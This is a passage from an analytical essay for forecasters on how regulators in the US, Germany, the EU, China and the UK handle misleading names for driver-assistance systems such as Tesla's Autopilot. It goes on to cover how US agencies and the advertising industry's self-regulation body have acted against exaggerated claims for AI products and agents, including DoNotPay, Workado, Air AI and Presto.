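Most drivers were also wrong about Super Cruise, the only one of the five systems that let them take their hands off the wheel. Its name did not indicate this. A name can therefore lead drivers to underestimate a system as well as overestimate it, though overestimating is more dangerous.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity linked to the American motoring organisation AAA, tested one system under two names. Morris (2020), in *What's in a name?*, reports that half of the 90 drivers heard about "AutonoDrive" and how it would reduce their workload, while the other half heard about "DriveAssist" and their duty to monitor it. Both groups heard accurate descriptions of the system's abilities, but 42% of the "AutonoDrive" group overestimated them, compared with 11% of the "DriveAssist"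 group.

With 45 people in each group, those percentages represent about 19 and 5 drivers. The 31-percentage-point gap has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the effect is very probably real but could be anywhere from 14 to 48 points.

Both groups then drove a Cadillac with Super Cruise, without learning the system's real name. The "AutonoDrive" drivers spent 30% more time with their hands off the wheel. They were also much more likely to take longer than five seconds to respond when the car prompted them to take control.

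The two groups heard different sales pitches as well as different names, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the name from the effect of the pitch. It is still a fair test of marketing, since a company that gives its system an ambitious name usually makes an ambitious pitch too.

Experience with a system may matter more than its name. In 2022 the IIHS asked about 600 regular users of three systems whether they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. The share who said yes was 53% for Super Cruise, 42% for Autopilot and 12% for ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise ranked highest even though drivers in the earlier survey had found its name less ambitious than "Autopilot". Its users may have relaxed because the car let them take their hands off the wheel, or the system may have attracted more trusting drivers.

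None of these studies shows that a name causes crashes. Surveys record what people say they would do, which may differ from what they do in traffic. The 2019 survey also left out the manual, warnings and alarms that an owner encounters. The AAA experiment measured behaviour, but on a short drive that participants knew was a test.

Better evidence would come from comparing drivers who use the same software under different names. Tesla came close to creating these conditions in October 2026, when it renamed its European software without any confirmed change to the cars. Its cabin cameras check whether drivers are watching the road, so the company could compare their attention before and after the renaming. New customers would be a better test, because existing owners already knew the old name.

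Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive engineering, told Morris that he wanted carmakers to use standard names for individual features, such as automatic emergency braking, alongside their own brands. He did not expect US safety regulators to set naming standards. The names he considered potentially confusing in 2020 included Daimler's "Drive Pilot". Mercedes-Benz later used that name much more accurately, for a Level 3 system.

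### Three ways to regulate a name

Many countries ban misleading statements in advertising without listing forbidden words. A regulator or competitor complains about an advertisement, and a court decides what an ordinary buyer would take it to mean. This method can handle wording that nobody anticipated, but it is slow, and the company can often keep using the name until the case ends.

A government can also restrict a list of specific terms, such as "self-driving", by banning them from advertisements for driver assistance or reserving them for vehicles that meet a legal standard. Nobody then has to prove that buyers were confused, but a company can look for an equally strong word that is not on the list.

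Officials can also consider the name when they decide whether to approve a vehicle. This gives them a great deal of influence, because a company that needs approval has more to lose from a delay than from changing the name. The negotiations are often private, so outsiders may not learn how much the name mattered.

| Method | Examples | Who decides | What a new name may reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
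| Ban on misleading statements | California; German competition law | A judge or regulator, case by case | A ruling, or fear of one |
| List of restricted terms | China's 2025 instructions; the UK's 2024 Act | The authority that writes the list | The words on the list |
| Approval that takes the name into account | UN Regulation 171; the talks between Tesla and Germany | The officials who approve the vehicle | What those officials will accept |

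### California's case against Tesla

California's Department of Motor Vehicles licenses the companies that make and sell cars in the state, and it can suspend those licences for false advertising. According to Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*, it often needs the approval of an administrative law judge, who hears evidence from both sides less formally than in a trial.

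The DMV began investigating Tesla in May 2021 and filed a complaint in July 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). The department itself dates its accusations against Tesla's two licences to November 2023. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to Tesla's statement that it had designed the system for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

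Tesla asked for the California DMV's false advertising case to be dismissed and lost in June 2024. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) pointed out that the ruling did not address whether the accusations were true. By then Tesla had added "Supervised" to the name of its software. It had not been ordered to do so, but the pending case could stop it from selling cars in California. A forecaster should therefore treat the change as only partly voluntary.

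The hearing ran from 21 to 25 July 2025. According to Electrek (2025), the DMV asked for both licences to be suspended for at least 30 days and for restitution in an amount to be set at a later hearing. On 20 November the judge proposed 30-day suspensions.

The DMV adopted the judge's findings on 16 December but reduced the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently set aside the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence, so the company's California factory was no longer at risk. Tesla had 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days. The DMV demanded no further change to "Full Self-Driving Capability" because Tesla had already replaced it with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

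According to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*, the judge said "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers, but called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla withdrew "Autopilot" and kept "Full Self-Driving" with a qualifier, so someone who looked only at which name was withdrawn would wrongly infer that the judge had criticised "Autopilot" more harshly.

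On 17 February 2026 the California DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences. Tesla had already sued to overturn the finding, in a complaint dated 13 February. According to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, this is case 26STCP00629 in the Superior Court of California. The suit appeared to be still pending in early December.

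A company can reasonably obey an order to protect its sales while disputing the finding behind it, especially if customers and crash victims might use that finding in their own lawsuits. Electrek, however, finds it contradictory that Tesla would comply with the decision and then fight it. The suit also shows that compliance is not an admission, since Tesla gave up "Autopilot" while still maintaining that the name had been lawful.

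California also has a statute written for this problem. Senate Bill 1398, in force since January 2023, applies to partial driving automation (Level 2). A manufacturer or dealer may not name or advertise such a feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to believe it makes the car autonomous. They must also give the buyer a separate notice that names the feature and describes its functions and limits. The DMV opened its case before the statute existed, so it first relied on older rules on misleading advertising.

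Under the statute, a company can describe a feature as autonomous only if the feature is above Level 2, and California then requires permits and reports that it does not require for driver assistance. A company's decision to accept those duties is therefore better evidence of confidence in its software than the name is.

### Tesla's defence

Tesla has argued that the DMV knew about the names "Autopilot" from 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" from 2016 and did nothing, and that the company relied on this "implicit approval". A long delay may be unfair to a company that has built a brand, but it has no bearing on whether the name misled people, so forecasters can't infer from a regulator's silence that a label is accurate.

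Tesla also argued that California's rules restrict truthful speech, which the US Constitution protects. That protection does not extend to misleading advertising, so the argument succeeds only if the names were not misleading.

In its lawsuit, Tesla mainly argues that the DMV never showed that any California consumer was actually confused. But the judge considered what "a reasonable consumer likely would believe", as quoted in Guessing Headlights' *Tesla faces a 90-day Ultimatum in California*, and that test does not obviously require a confused witness. Tesla's own evidence was also unhelpful to it. According to Electrek, a survey by a polling expert Tesla hired found that the systems' names left about a third of buyers at least partly confused about their abilities. That is a large share when the mistake could be fatal, even though most buyers were apparently not confused.

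Tesla's best argument is that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing repeated warnings that the car is not autonomous. The AAA experiment is some evidence against this argument, since many "AutonoDrive" drivers overestimated the system even after hearing an accurate description. But those drivers were new to the system, while a Tesla owner sees the warnings for months.

Customers who want their money back face a harder task than the DMV does. In a separate class action, a federal appeals court ruled in October 2026 that drivers could not sue as a group, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. They had not proved that they all saw the same statement about hardware on Tesla's website. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have asked the full court to review the decision. A saved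 web page is still enough for a forecaster because it proves what a company published on a given day, even though it does not prove who read it.

### Germany's objections, from 2016 to 2026

German officials objected to Tesla's names long before California did. In 2016 the transport minister wrote to Tesla and asked it to stop using "Autopilot", according to IBTimes UK's *Tesla must scrap 'misleading' Autopilot name, says German transport minister*. Officials also wrote to Tesla owners that the system was driver assistance. According to Digital Trends, the reason given in the letter was that too many people expected too much of the system. The minister's letter was only a request, and Tesla kept the name. In October of that year it introduced an even stronger name, "full self-driving hardware".

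The name may have confused experts as well. Der Spiegel, a German news magazine, published excerpts from an internal Federal Highway Research Institute report that called Autopilot a "significant traffic hazard". Electrek's *Tesla issues thorough response following harsh critique of Autopilot by German authorities* objected that the researchers appeared to have judged it as a self-driving system, which it was not. If that is right, the finding partly reflected the gap between what the name suggested and what the system was, and the same software might have done better in a test of driver assistance.

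In 2020, a Munich court ruled that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot was misleading. The Wettbewerbszentrale, an association through which German businesses police unfair competition, had sued Tesla, arguing that buyers would think a car with Autopilot could drive itself. It also objected to Tesla's promise of "automatic driving in town".

A higher Munich court reversed the decision in October 2021. According to Loveday (2022), in *Tesla Reportedly Wins Autopilot & FSD Marketing Lawsuit In Germany*, Tesla could keep the name because anyone who visited its website could learn that the cars were not fully autonomous. The same argument about warnings later failed in California. Although the two courts applied different laws to different advertisements, their rulings show that a name can be lawful in one place and unlawful in another while the software is much the same.

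Tesla reportedly could no longer advertise a future feature in Germany as "coming soon" or due "by the end of the year" and had to give an expected date. Forecasters should welcome this because a dated promise is much easier to score than a vague one. Loveday's account is secondhand, however, so a forecaster who wants to use the rule should first check the judgment.

In September 2026 Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, met Tesla to discuss technical details and liability. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tesla offered the name "Tesla Assisted Driving" because the ministry considered the old name misleading. In October Bilger announced that Germany would push for fast approval of the software across the EU. If that failed, Germany would consider what it could do alone, as it had not yet recognised the Dutch approval from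 April.

Whether this change was compelled depends on how strictly the term is defined. TechRadar's *Tesla forced to rename 'misleading' Full Self-Driving technology* presents it as forced, but the ministry said Tesla had offered the new name, and Bilger called the old one only "somewhat misleading". No published order required the change. But Tesla had refused a German request to drop a name in 2016 and then won in court, and it agreed to this change only when it needed Germany's support.

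In February 2026 California's DMV accepted the old name, "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", as a correction, but in October the German ministry considered it misleading.

### The Dutch approval and the EU vote

UN Regulation 171, which entered into force in September 2024, sets technical requirements for advanced driver assistance. Many countries, including the EU members, use UN vehicle regulations to approve new cars, but the United States does not. Regulation 171 also bars manufacturers from describing a system in a way that would mislead customers about its abilities and limits. Officials can therefore question an exaggerated description while deciding whether to approve the vehicle, instead of waiting for complaints.

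The Dutch approval of Tesla's software shows that officials can accept a system without endorsing its name. They assessed the software for more than 18 months, according to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*, and approved it in April 2026 under the name "FSD Supervised". Claims Journal reported that the officials' announcement of the approval also said a car with the software "is not self-driving". The European version lacks the "Mad Max" mode, which can drive far above the speed limit in the United States.

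The regulator's approval is good evidence that the software can work acceptably with an attentive driver. The statement that the car is not self-driving describes the approved arrangement, in which a person remains responsible, but a forecaster can't tell from it how often that person has to intervene.

Germany's support mattered a great deal to Tesla. EU-wide approval requires votes from at least 15 countries that together represent at least 65% of the EU's population, and Germany has nearly a fifth of the EU's people. Without Germany, the countries in favour would need to contain about four-fifths of the remaining population.

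The new name has not been enough to win EU approval. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported on 25 November that nearly a dozen countries had followed the Dutch, but that two earlier committee meetings had ended without a vote. The committee then moved its next meeting from 1 to 15 December. *Q&A* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, says a vote is possible at that meeting. Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, reports that the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before the system can be approved.

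Stan reports that Sweden and France have been concerned about speeding. The German ministry defended the 10% margin it had agreed with Tesla, saying that slightly exceeding the speed limit can help traffic flow. A forecaster who wants to know why approval has taken so long would learn more from the dispute over speed than from the name change.

### Lists of terms in China and the UK

In April 2025 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called in nearly 60 representatives of carmakers and suppliers and told them to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" to advertise driver assistance. About two weeks earlier, three people had died in the crash of a Xiaomi car whose driver assistance had been on until seconds before the impact. The ministry told companies to state the level of automation and call Level 2 systems "combined driver assistance". It also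 restricted testing or adding such features through remote software updates without approval.

In August 2025 the ministry and China's market regulator published a draft notice that would forbid names and marketing implying that drivers could use such a system as if it drove by itself. The instructions also probably explain why Tesla's Chinese name, which still included "Intelligent" in 2025, lost the word in 2026, since officials had objected to "smart driving".

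Chinese carmakers replaced "smart driving" with "assisted driving" in much of their advertising within weeks of the meeting. A forecaster who read each change as a company's private admission of failure would have counted one instruction from a ministry many times.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers reserve terms that businesses may use to market a vehicle only if the government has authorised it as self-driving. In 2025 the government consulted on protecting terms including "self-driving" and "driverless", and said it aimed to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way that is likely to confuse drivers about whether it can drive itself safely and legally, even if the marketing uses no reserved term.

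TechRadar reports that Tesla's new European name also applies in the UK, which is outside the EU and has no vote on the Dutch approval. Tesla may want one name for the whole region. But if "self-driving" became a protected term in the UK, Tesla would have had to drop "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" there anyway, because adding "(Supervised)" does not make a driver-assistance system an authorised self-driving car.

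Governments also relabel their own categories. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a briefing by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that "highly or fully automated driving" in German traffic law means only SAE Level 3. "Full automation" is also the standard German name for Level 5, and the briefing itself sometimes uses "fully automated" for Level 4. A government bill from January 2026 would replace the legal phrase with "automated driving", in line with international usage. If it becomes law, the German rules for Level 3 cars will no longer use the word "fully", even though the cars will not have changed.

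### What forecasters can learn from a regulated name

Once a name is regulated, a new name mainly reflects what the law requires or what the company expects officials to accept. The name can even become more modest while the system improves. In October 2026 the German ministry called "Full Self-Driving" misleading but, in the same statement, praised the software's performance in cities, where drivers rarely had to intervene. Anyone who saw only the new name would have thought the system was weaker than the ministry did.

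The ministry's praise is also limited as evidence, because the ministry said "rarely" without giving a number and was by then supporting Tesla's application. A published count of interventions on known roads would be far more useful.

Restricting a word can make its use more informative. Under the UK's rules, a carmaker will need government authorisation to advertise a car as "self-driving", so the word will be strong evidence that the car has passed an official assessment. Its absence will be less informative, because a company might have a capable system but not have applied yet.

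Regulators' findings of fact are often better evidence than names, but they address only narrow legal questions. The DMV found that Teslas with the advertised features could not drive as autonomous vehicles when Tesla published the advertisements and "cannot now". California defines an autonomous vehicle as one that can drive without a person controlling or monitoring it. A car fails that test whether it needs help every 100 miles or every 50,000 miles, so the finding shows that Tesla's customer cars were below the threshold in December 2025, but not how far below.

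The background section of the DMV's February 2026 announcement repeats the phrase "cannot now" from the December finding, so the announcement should not count as a second assessment. The finding also does not cover Tesla's robotaxis in Texas.

Safety investigations can reveal specific mistakes that a product name does not. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas after connecting 58 incidents to Full Self-Driving, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, Electrek reports. The investigation focused on cars that ran red lights or drove into opposing lanes. These figures do not give a failure rate, but a forecaster can check whether later versions make the same mistakes.

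## How regulators treat claims about AI products and agents

Carmakers in Europe need official approval before selling a driving system, but most AI software goes on sale without it. Regulators usually examine a software company's claims later, often after customers or investors have lost money.

### The American rule

In the United States, a company that advertises what its product can do must tell the truth and must already have evidence for the claim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this on behalf of consumers and small businesses, under a law against unfair or deceptive practices. It can act against false claims and against claims the company could not support when it made them. For example, if a company advertises 98% accuracy without testing, the advertisement can break the law even if later tests confirm the figure.

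The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces laws that prohibit companies from raising money by making an untrue statement about something important or leaving out a fact that investors need to avoid being misled. Under one of these laws, the SEC only has to show that the company was negligent, not that it meant to deceive anyone.

Neither agency needs a legal definition of "AI" or "agent" to do this. The table lists the main cases and how the agencies described each product.

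| Company | Claim | What the product did | Legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | "The world's first robot lawyer" | Wrote legal letters that no lawyer had tested | False or unsupported claims to consumers | $193,000; no claims to replace professionals without evidence |
| Workado | Over 98% accuracy at detecting AI-written text | About 53% on non-academic text | False or unsupported claims to consumers | No accuracy claims without evidence |
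| Air AI | Software that does a full-time phone agent's whole job | Often failed to place calls or book appointments | Deceptive claims; telemarketing and business-opportunity rules | $50,000 of an $18 million judgment; sales ban |
| Delphia and Global Predictions | AI that predicts markets | Lacked the advertised AI abilities | False statements by investment advisers | $225,000 and $175,000 |
| Presto | Drive-through ordering without human order takers | Relied on workers abroad to enter orders | Misleading statements to investors | Order to stop; no fine |

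All six companies settled, so no court tested the agencies' accounts at trial.

### A robot lawyer and an AI detector

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to its "robot lawyer" for $36 every two months. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc.*, a customer who wanted to sue over an assault typed a short phrase about the incident and received a half-page demand letter. The company had not tested the quality of most of its legal features or hired lawyers to do so.

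DoNotPay kept using the "robot lawyer" label after twice telling the State Bar of California otherwise, so a forecaster who relied on either statement to date the relabeling would have been wrong. In January 2022 the company's chief executive told the Bar, which was investigating the service, that DoNotPay would stop using the phrase "world's first robot lawyer". In March 2023 the FTC saved copies of the company's website that still used it. That June, DoNotPay told the Bar that it had removed "robot lawyer" from its website and social media, but the FTC found the old claims on TikTok in August and in two app stores in November.

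The settlement also required DoNotPay to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features, according to the FTC. It barred the company from claiming without evidence that the service could replace a professional, so DoNotPay could use the old label again if it could show that an improved product matched it.

Workado's claim was easier to test because it contained a number. The company advertised that its detector could tell human writing from AI writing with over 98% accuracy. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) explains that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic text, whereas customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy. On non-academic AI-written text it was right about 53% of the time, little better than chance. Workado had claimed a narrow system's accuracy for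 a much wider range of uses.

Workado must now post a description of its evidence within a day of making a new claim about a detector's effectiveness. These descriptions are more useful to forecasters than the fall in the advertised figure, because forecasters can use them to judge the evidence for themselves.

### "Autonomous" phone agents and shoppers

The FTC's lawsuit against Air AI is the case closest to agent washing. The company said its software could hold phone conversations of up to 40 minutes, "autonomously take actions across 5,000 plus applications", and do "the entire job of a full time agent" without training or management. Licences to use and resell it cost between $25,000 and $100,000.

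The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) gives a very different account, in which the software often could not place calls, schedule appointments or record an email address, and customers had to write answers in advance for every likely question. One licence holder spent months building an agent to answer questions about house plans. The agent read out parts of the script that were not meant to be spoken, hung up on people and invented answers.

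The FTC announced a settlement with Air AI's operators on 24 March 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026). The FTC banned them from selling business opportunities and agreed to suspend all but $50,000 of the $18 million judgment because they could not pay it.

In Air AI's claim about a full-time agent, "agent" meant a human sales representative. The FTC compared the software with specific promises about that person's work, so the case didn't depend on what counts as an AI agent. The size of the judgment is a poor measure of how far Air AI overstated its technology, because much of the complaint concerned false promises of earnings and refunds.

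The meaning of "autonomous" matters more in the case against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's survey of SEC cases, reports that he raised more than $40 million by claiming that the app's AI completed purchases "without human intervention". Prosecutors and the SEC allege that the app's automation rate was "effectively zero" and that contractors in the Philippines, and later Romania, placed the orders by hand. Saniger pleaded not guilty. In June 2026, Quinn Emanuel described the case as the first about a company's AI disclosures to head towards trial instead of a settlement, with pretrial motions in the criminal case due in September.

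A trial might not settle how much human help a product can have and still be called "autonomous." If the government proves that people placed nearly all the orders, the court will not have to decide whether a product that needs human help with 10% of them can be called autonomous.

### Presto and the missing order takers

Presto sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The company reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%, which investors could easily take to mean that the AI handled nearly every order alone. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2025) found that Presto counted only interventions by restaurant staff, not those by workers in places such as the Philippines and India who read a transcript of what the customer had said and entered the order.

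| Date | What Presto told investors | Who entered orders in Presto's own system |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to May 2023 | The system eliminated human order taking | People, every time |
| 17 November 2023 | People were needed for over 70% of orders | People, about 70% of the time at pilot sites and every time at most others |
| 14 December 2023 | The 70% applied only to pilot sites; elsewhere it was 100% | The same |

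Presto's executives knew the wording was a problem. In October 2022 one warned colleagues that "automation rate" wrongly implied that nobody was supervising the system. In January 2023 another objected that the company was not telling investors that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected its filings only after it learned of the SEC's investigation.

Until September 2022, all the units in restaurants also ran on another company's technology, which Presto described as its own. Any apparent progress by Presto in voice AI that year was therefore evidence of its supplier's progress.

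Presto later introduced a version called "Pure AI". Verdict Foodservice reports that it works without the remote staff and passes an order to a restaurant employee when it cannot finish. The name distinguishes it from the old system, but is evidence of progress only if restaurant employees have not taken over most of the remote staff's work. To judge that, a forecaster would need to know how often the system hands over an order.

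### What advertisers change when their own industry objects

The advertising industry also polices itself. In the United States, the National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the non-profit BBB National Programs, reviews advertisements and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone.

In June 2025 the NAD reviewed Microsoft's claims for its Copilot assistant. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025) reports that Microsoft had evidence for some claims about what Copilot could do, but that the NAD wanted it to change or drop others. One problem was that Microsoft used the name "Copilot" across its Office programs, while a related feature, Business Chat, worked differently. The NAD recommended that Microsoft disclose any important limits on how Business Chat helps users, according to BBB National Programs' *Monthly Case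 Report Summary* (2025).

The other problem was a productivity claim that Microsoft based on a study of users' perceptions, but people can feel more productive without getting more done. TweakTown's *Industry watchdog tells Microsoft it must change Copilot advertising relating to productivity* reports that Microsoft agreed to modify the claim, although it disagreed with parts of the decision. A forecaster would have to compare copies of the Copilot page from before and after June 2025 to find out exactly which words changed. Any change would be weak evidence about the software, since the NAD objected to the study and did not find that Copilot had got worse.

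The NAD has also reviewed claims about features that do not exist yet. In *AI Is Amazing. Your Ads About It Still Have to Be True*, Mon concludes from the NAD's review of Apple's 2024 claims for Apple Intelligence that advertisers should separate features customers can use now from those still to come. The term "Full Self-Driving Capability" blurred the same distinction.

Mon (2026) reports in *NAD Continues To Scrutinize AI Claims* that by June 2026 the NAD had opened four AI-related inquiries in 12 months. The fourth concerned a system that detects falls. In August the NAD closed a case about a similar product from SafelyYou, which had advertised "over 99% accuracy" and described its system as "proven to reduce falls" (discussed in Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope*). These are separate claims, because a camera could detect every fall without preventing any.

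### Autonomy in EU law

The EU AI Act defines an AI system partly by its "varying levels of autonomy", meaning some degree of independence from human involvement. It doesn't include a scale for measuring autonomy or a separate category for agents. A chatbot and an agent that manages a company's accounts can both be AI systems under the Act, so a company cannot cite that status as evidence that its product is autonomous.

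A product's "intended purpose" matters more under the Act, and it depends partly on how the provider advertises the product. If a company starts advertising a general assistant as a tool for screening job applicants, the assistant could fall under the stricter rules for high-risk systems, even if the software stays the same.

EU consumer law has no special definition of "autonomous" either. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading claims about a product's main characteristics, and national authorities can require a seller to produce evidence for factual claims, which is similar to the American rule. This directive covers sales to consumers. Advertising for agents sold to companies falls under a separate directive on misleading advertising to businesses.

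### Is autonomy a matter of degree?

Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that the phrase "levels of autonomy" rests on a technical mistake. An ordinary chatbot runs its model once and returns text. In an agent, other software treats the model's output as an instruction, carries it out with a tool such as a database or an email account, feeds the result back to the model and repeats the cycle until the task is finished. They consider this a difference in kind, and object that a single scale treats a chatbot and an agent with access to live systems as though they differed only in how closely a person was watching.

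They are right that there is a threshold. An older, weaker model with access to a customer database can delete records, which a model without tools cannot do however little supervision it has. This helps forecasters because they can check whether a company has connected its product to tools much more easily than whether the product is "intelligent".

But systems beyond the threshold still differ by degree. Osmond and Jego describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the action. An agent may need confirmation for payments but not for searches, so autonomy in their sense can be partial. Their proposed definition of agentic AI requires only "minimal human intervention", which is also a matter of degree. Feng and colleagues keep the model and tools the same at all five of their levels and change only the user's role.

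The objection is also weaker against the AI Act than against a product label, because the Act's strictest duties depend mainly on what a system is for, not on its level of autonomy. Osmond and Jego make a better argument about purpose, which is that an agent chooses its own steps, so its developer may not be able to foresee everything it will do to reach an approved goal.

A forecaster should therefore ask whether a product can act on other systems and how often a person has to approve, correct or do the work. Presto's system could pass the first test even when a worker in Manila entered the order, so a forecaster would have needed the second question to discover the human labor.

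### Should the law protect the word "agent"?

No jurisdiction appears to reserve the term "AI agent" for products that meet a legal standard, as the UK plans to do with "self-driving". Osmond and Jego found no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI in major treaties, statutes or regulations.

The non-binding definitions conflict. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, reserves "agentic AI" for systems that coordinate several agents. New Zealand's guidance for businesses includes a single system that designs its own workflow and uses tools. One very capable agent working alone would therefore qualify as agentic AI under New Zealand's guidance but not under the European description.

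A protected term would make products easier to compare. It could also make them safer, because a customer who knew that an agent still needed checking might not give it unrestricted access to a bank account. Ambitious marketing made drivers less careful in the AAA experiment and could do the same to people who use office software.

The main objection to a legal definition is that it could soon be out of date. If a government had adopted the requirement for several agents, a company could have qualified by splitting a weak product into two parts, while a much better single agent could not have used the name. Another difficulty is that the UK can tie "self-driving" to an official authorisation of the vehicle, but no equivalent exists for software that files invoices.

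In the United States, a ban would also face a constitutional challenge like the one Tesla raised in California. A restriction on truthful advertising has to serve a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. Since even a thermostat is an agent under a standard textbook definition, a company could argue that calling its product an agent was truthful.

For now, the case against protecting the term "agent" is stronger. A phrase such as "without human intervention" would be a better candidate because it is a claim someone can check. Regulators could also require companies to publish the share of tasks that people, including contractors, complete or correct. The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose are another option and would be easier to update than a statute.

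### Using the cases in a forecast

Complaints and orders can contain facts that no product page would include, because investigators can demand internal messages and records. The SEC's order against Presto gives dated figures for the share of customer orders that people entered under two versions of the system. A forecaster could use these figures to correct an old estimate or settle a question about what Presto's software could do in 2023.

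However, regulators publish these facts late. The SEC published that order in January 2025, more than a year after the period it describes, and the software may have changed a great deal by then. A complaint also gives only the agency's side. When the FTC calls a claim unsupported, it may know only that the company did no proper tests. Its complaint against DoNotPay gives no error rate for the legal letters, so it can't show how far they fell short of a lawyer's.

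The record is also a very unrepresentative sample of AI companies. Many of the cases involve small firms and plain fraud. The FTC has sued a scheme that promised customers an "AI-powered Ecommerce Empire", and by June 2026 it had challenged "AI-powered" marketing services that allegedly did not use AI, according to Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2026). In August the SEC (2026) settled with GenesisAI, a start-up that had raised over $5.3 million from more than 4,000 people. The SEC's allegations concerned revenue, valuation and customer demand, so the case is not evidence that AI technology failed.

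Agencies with limited staff have good reason to choose cases they expect to win. If they do, nearly every case would involve a false claim whether 5% or 50% of AI companies exaggerate, so enforcement records cannot be used to estimate how common exaggeration is. The same selection is a problem for researchers who test a detector of AI washing on confirmed violations, as Wen and Guo did, because the detector may learn to find crude fraud and miss subtle overstatement.

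The number of cases can also change for legal reasons. Simpson Thacher reports that in spring 2026 a federal appeals court vacated a false-advertising order that the FTC had issued through its own administrative process. If the FTC brings fewer such cases as a result, the drop will not mean companies have become more honest.

The NAD's decisions partly fill the gap, since they cover large companies with real products, such as Microsoft and Apple. They address narrower questions, such as whether a study supports a claim or whether a feature is available yet. These questions are closer to the ones a forecaster has to answer about a leading AI developer than the question of whether a shopping app had any working AI.
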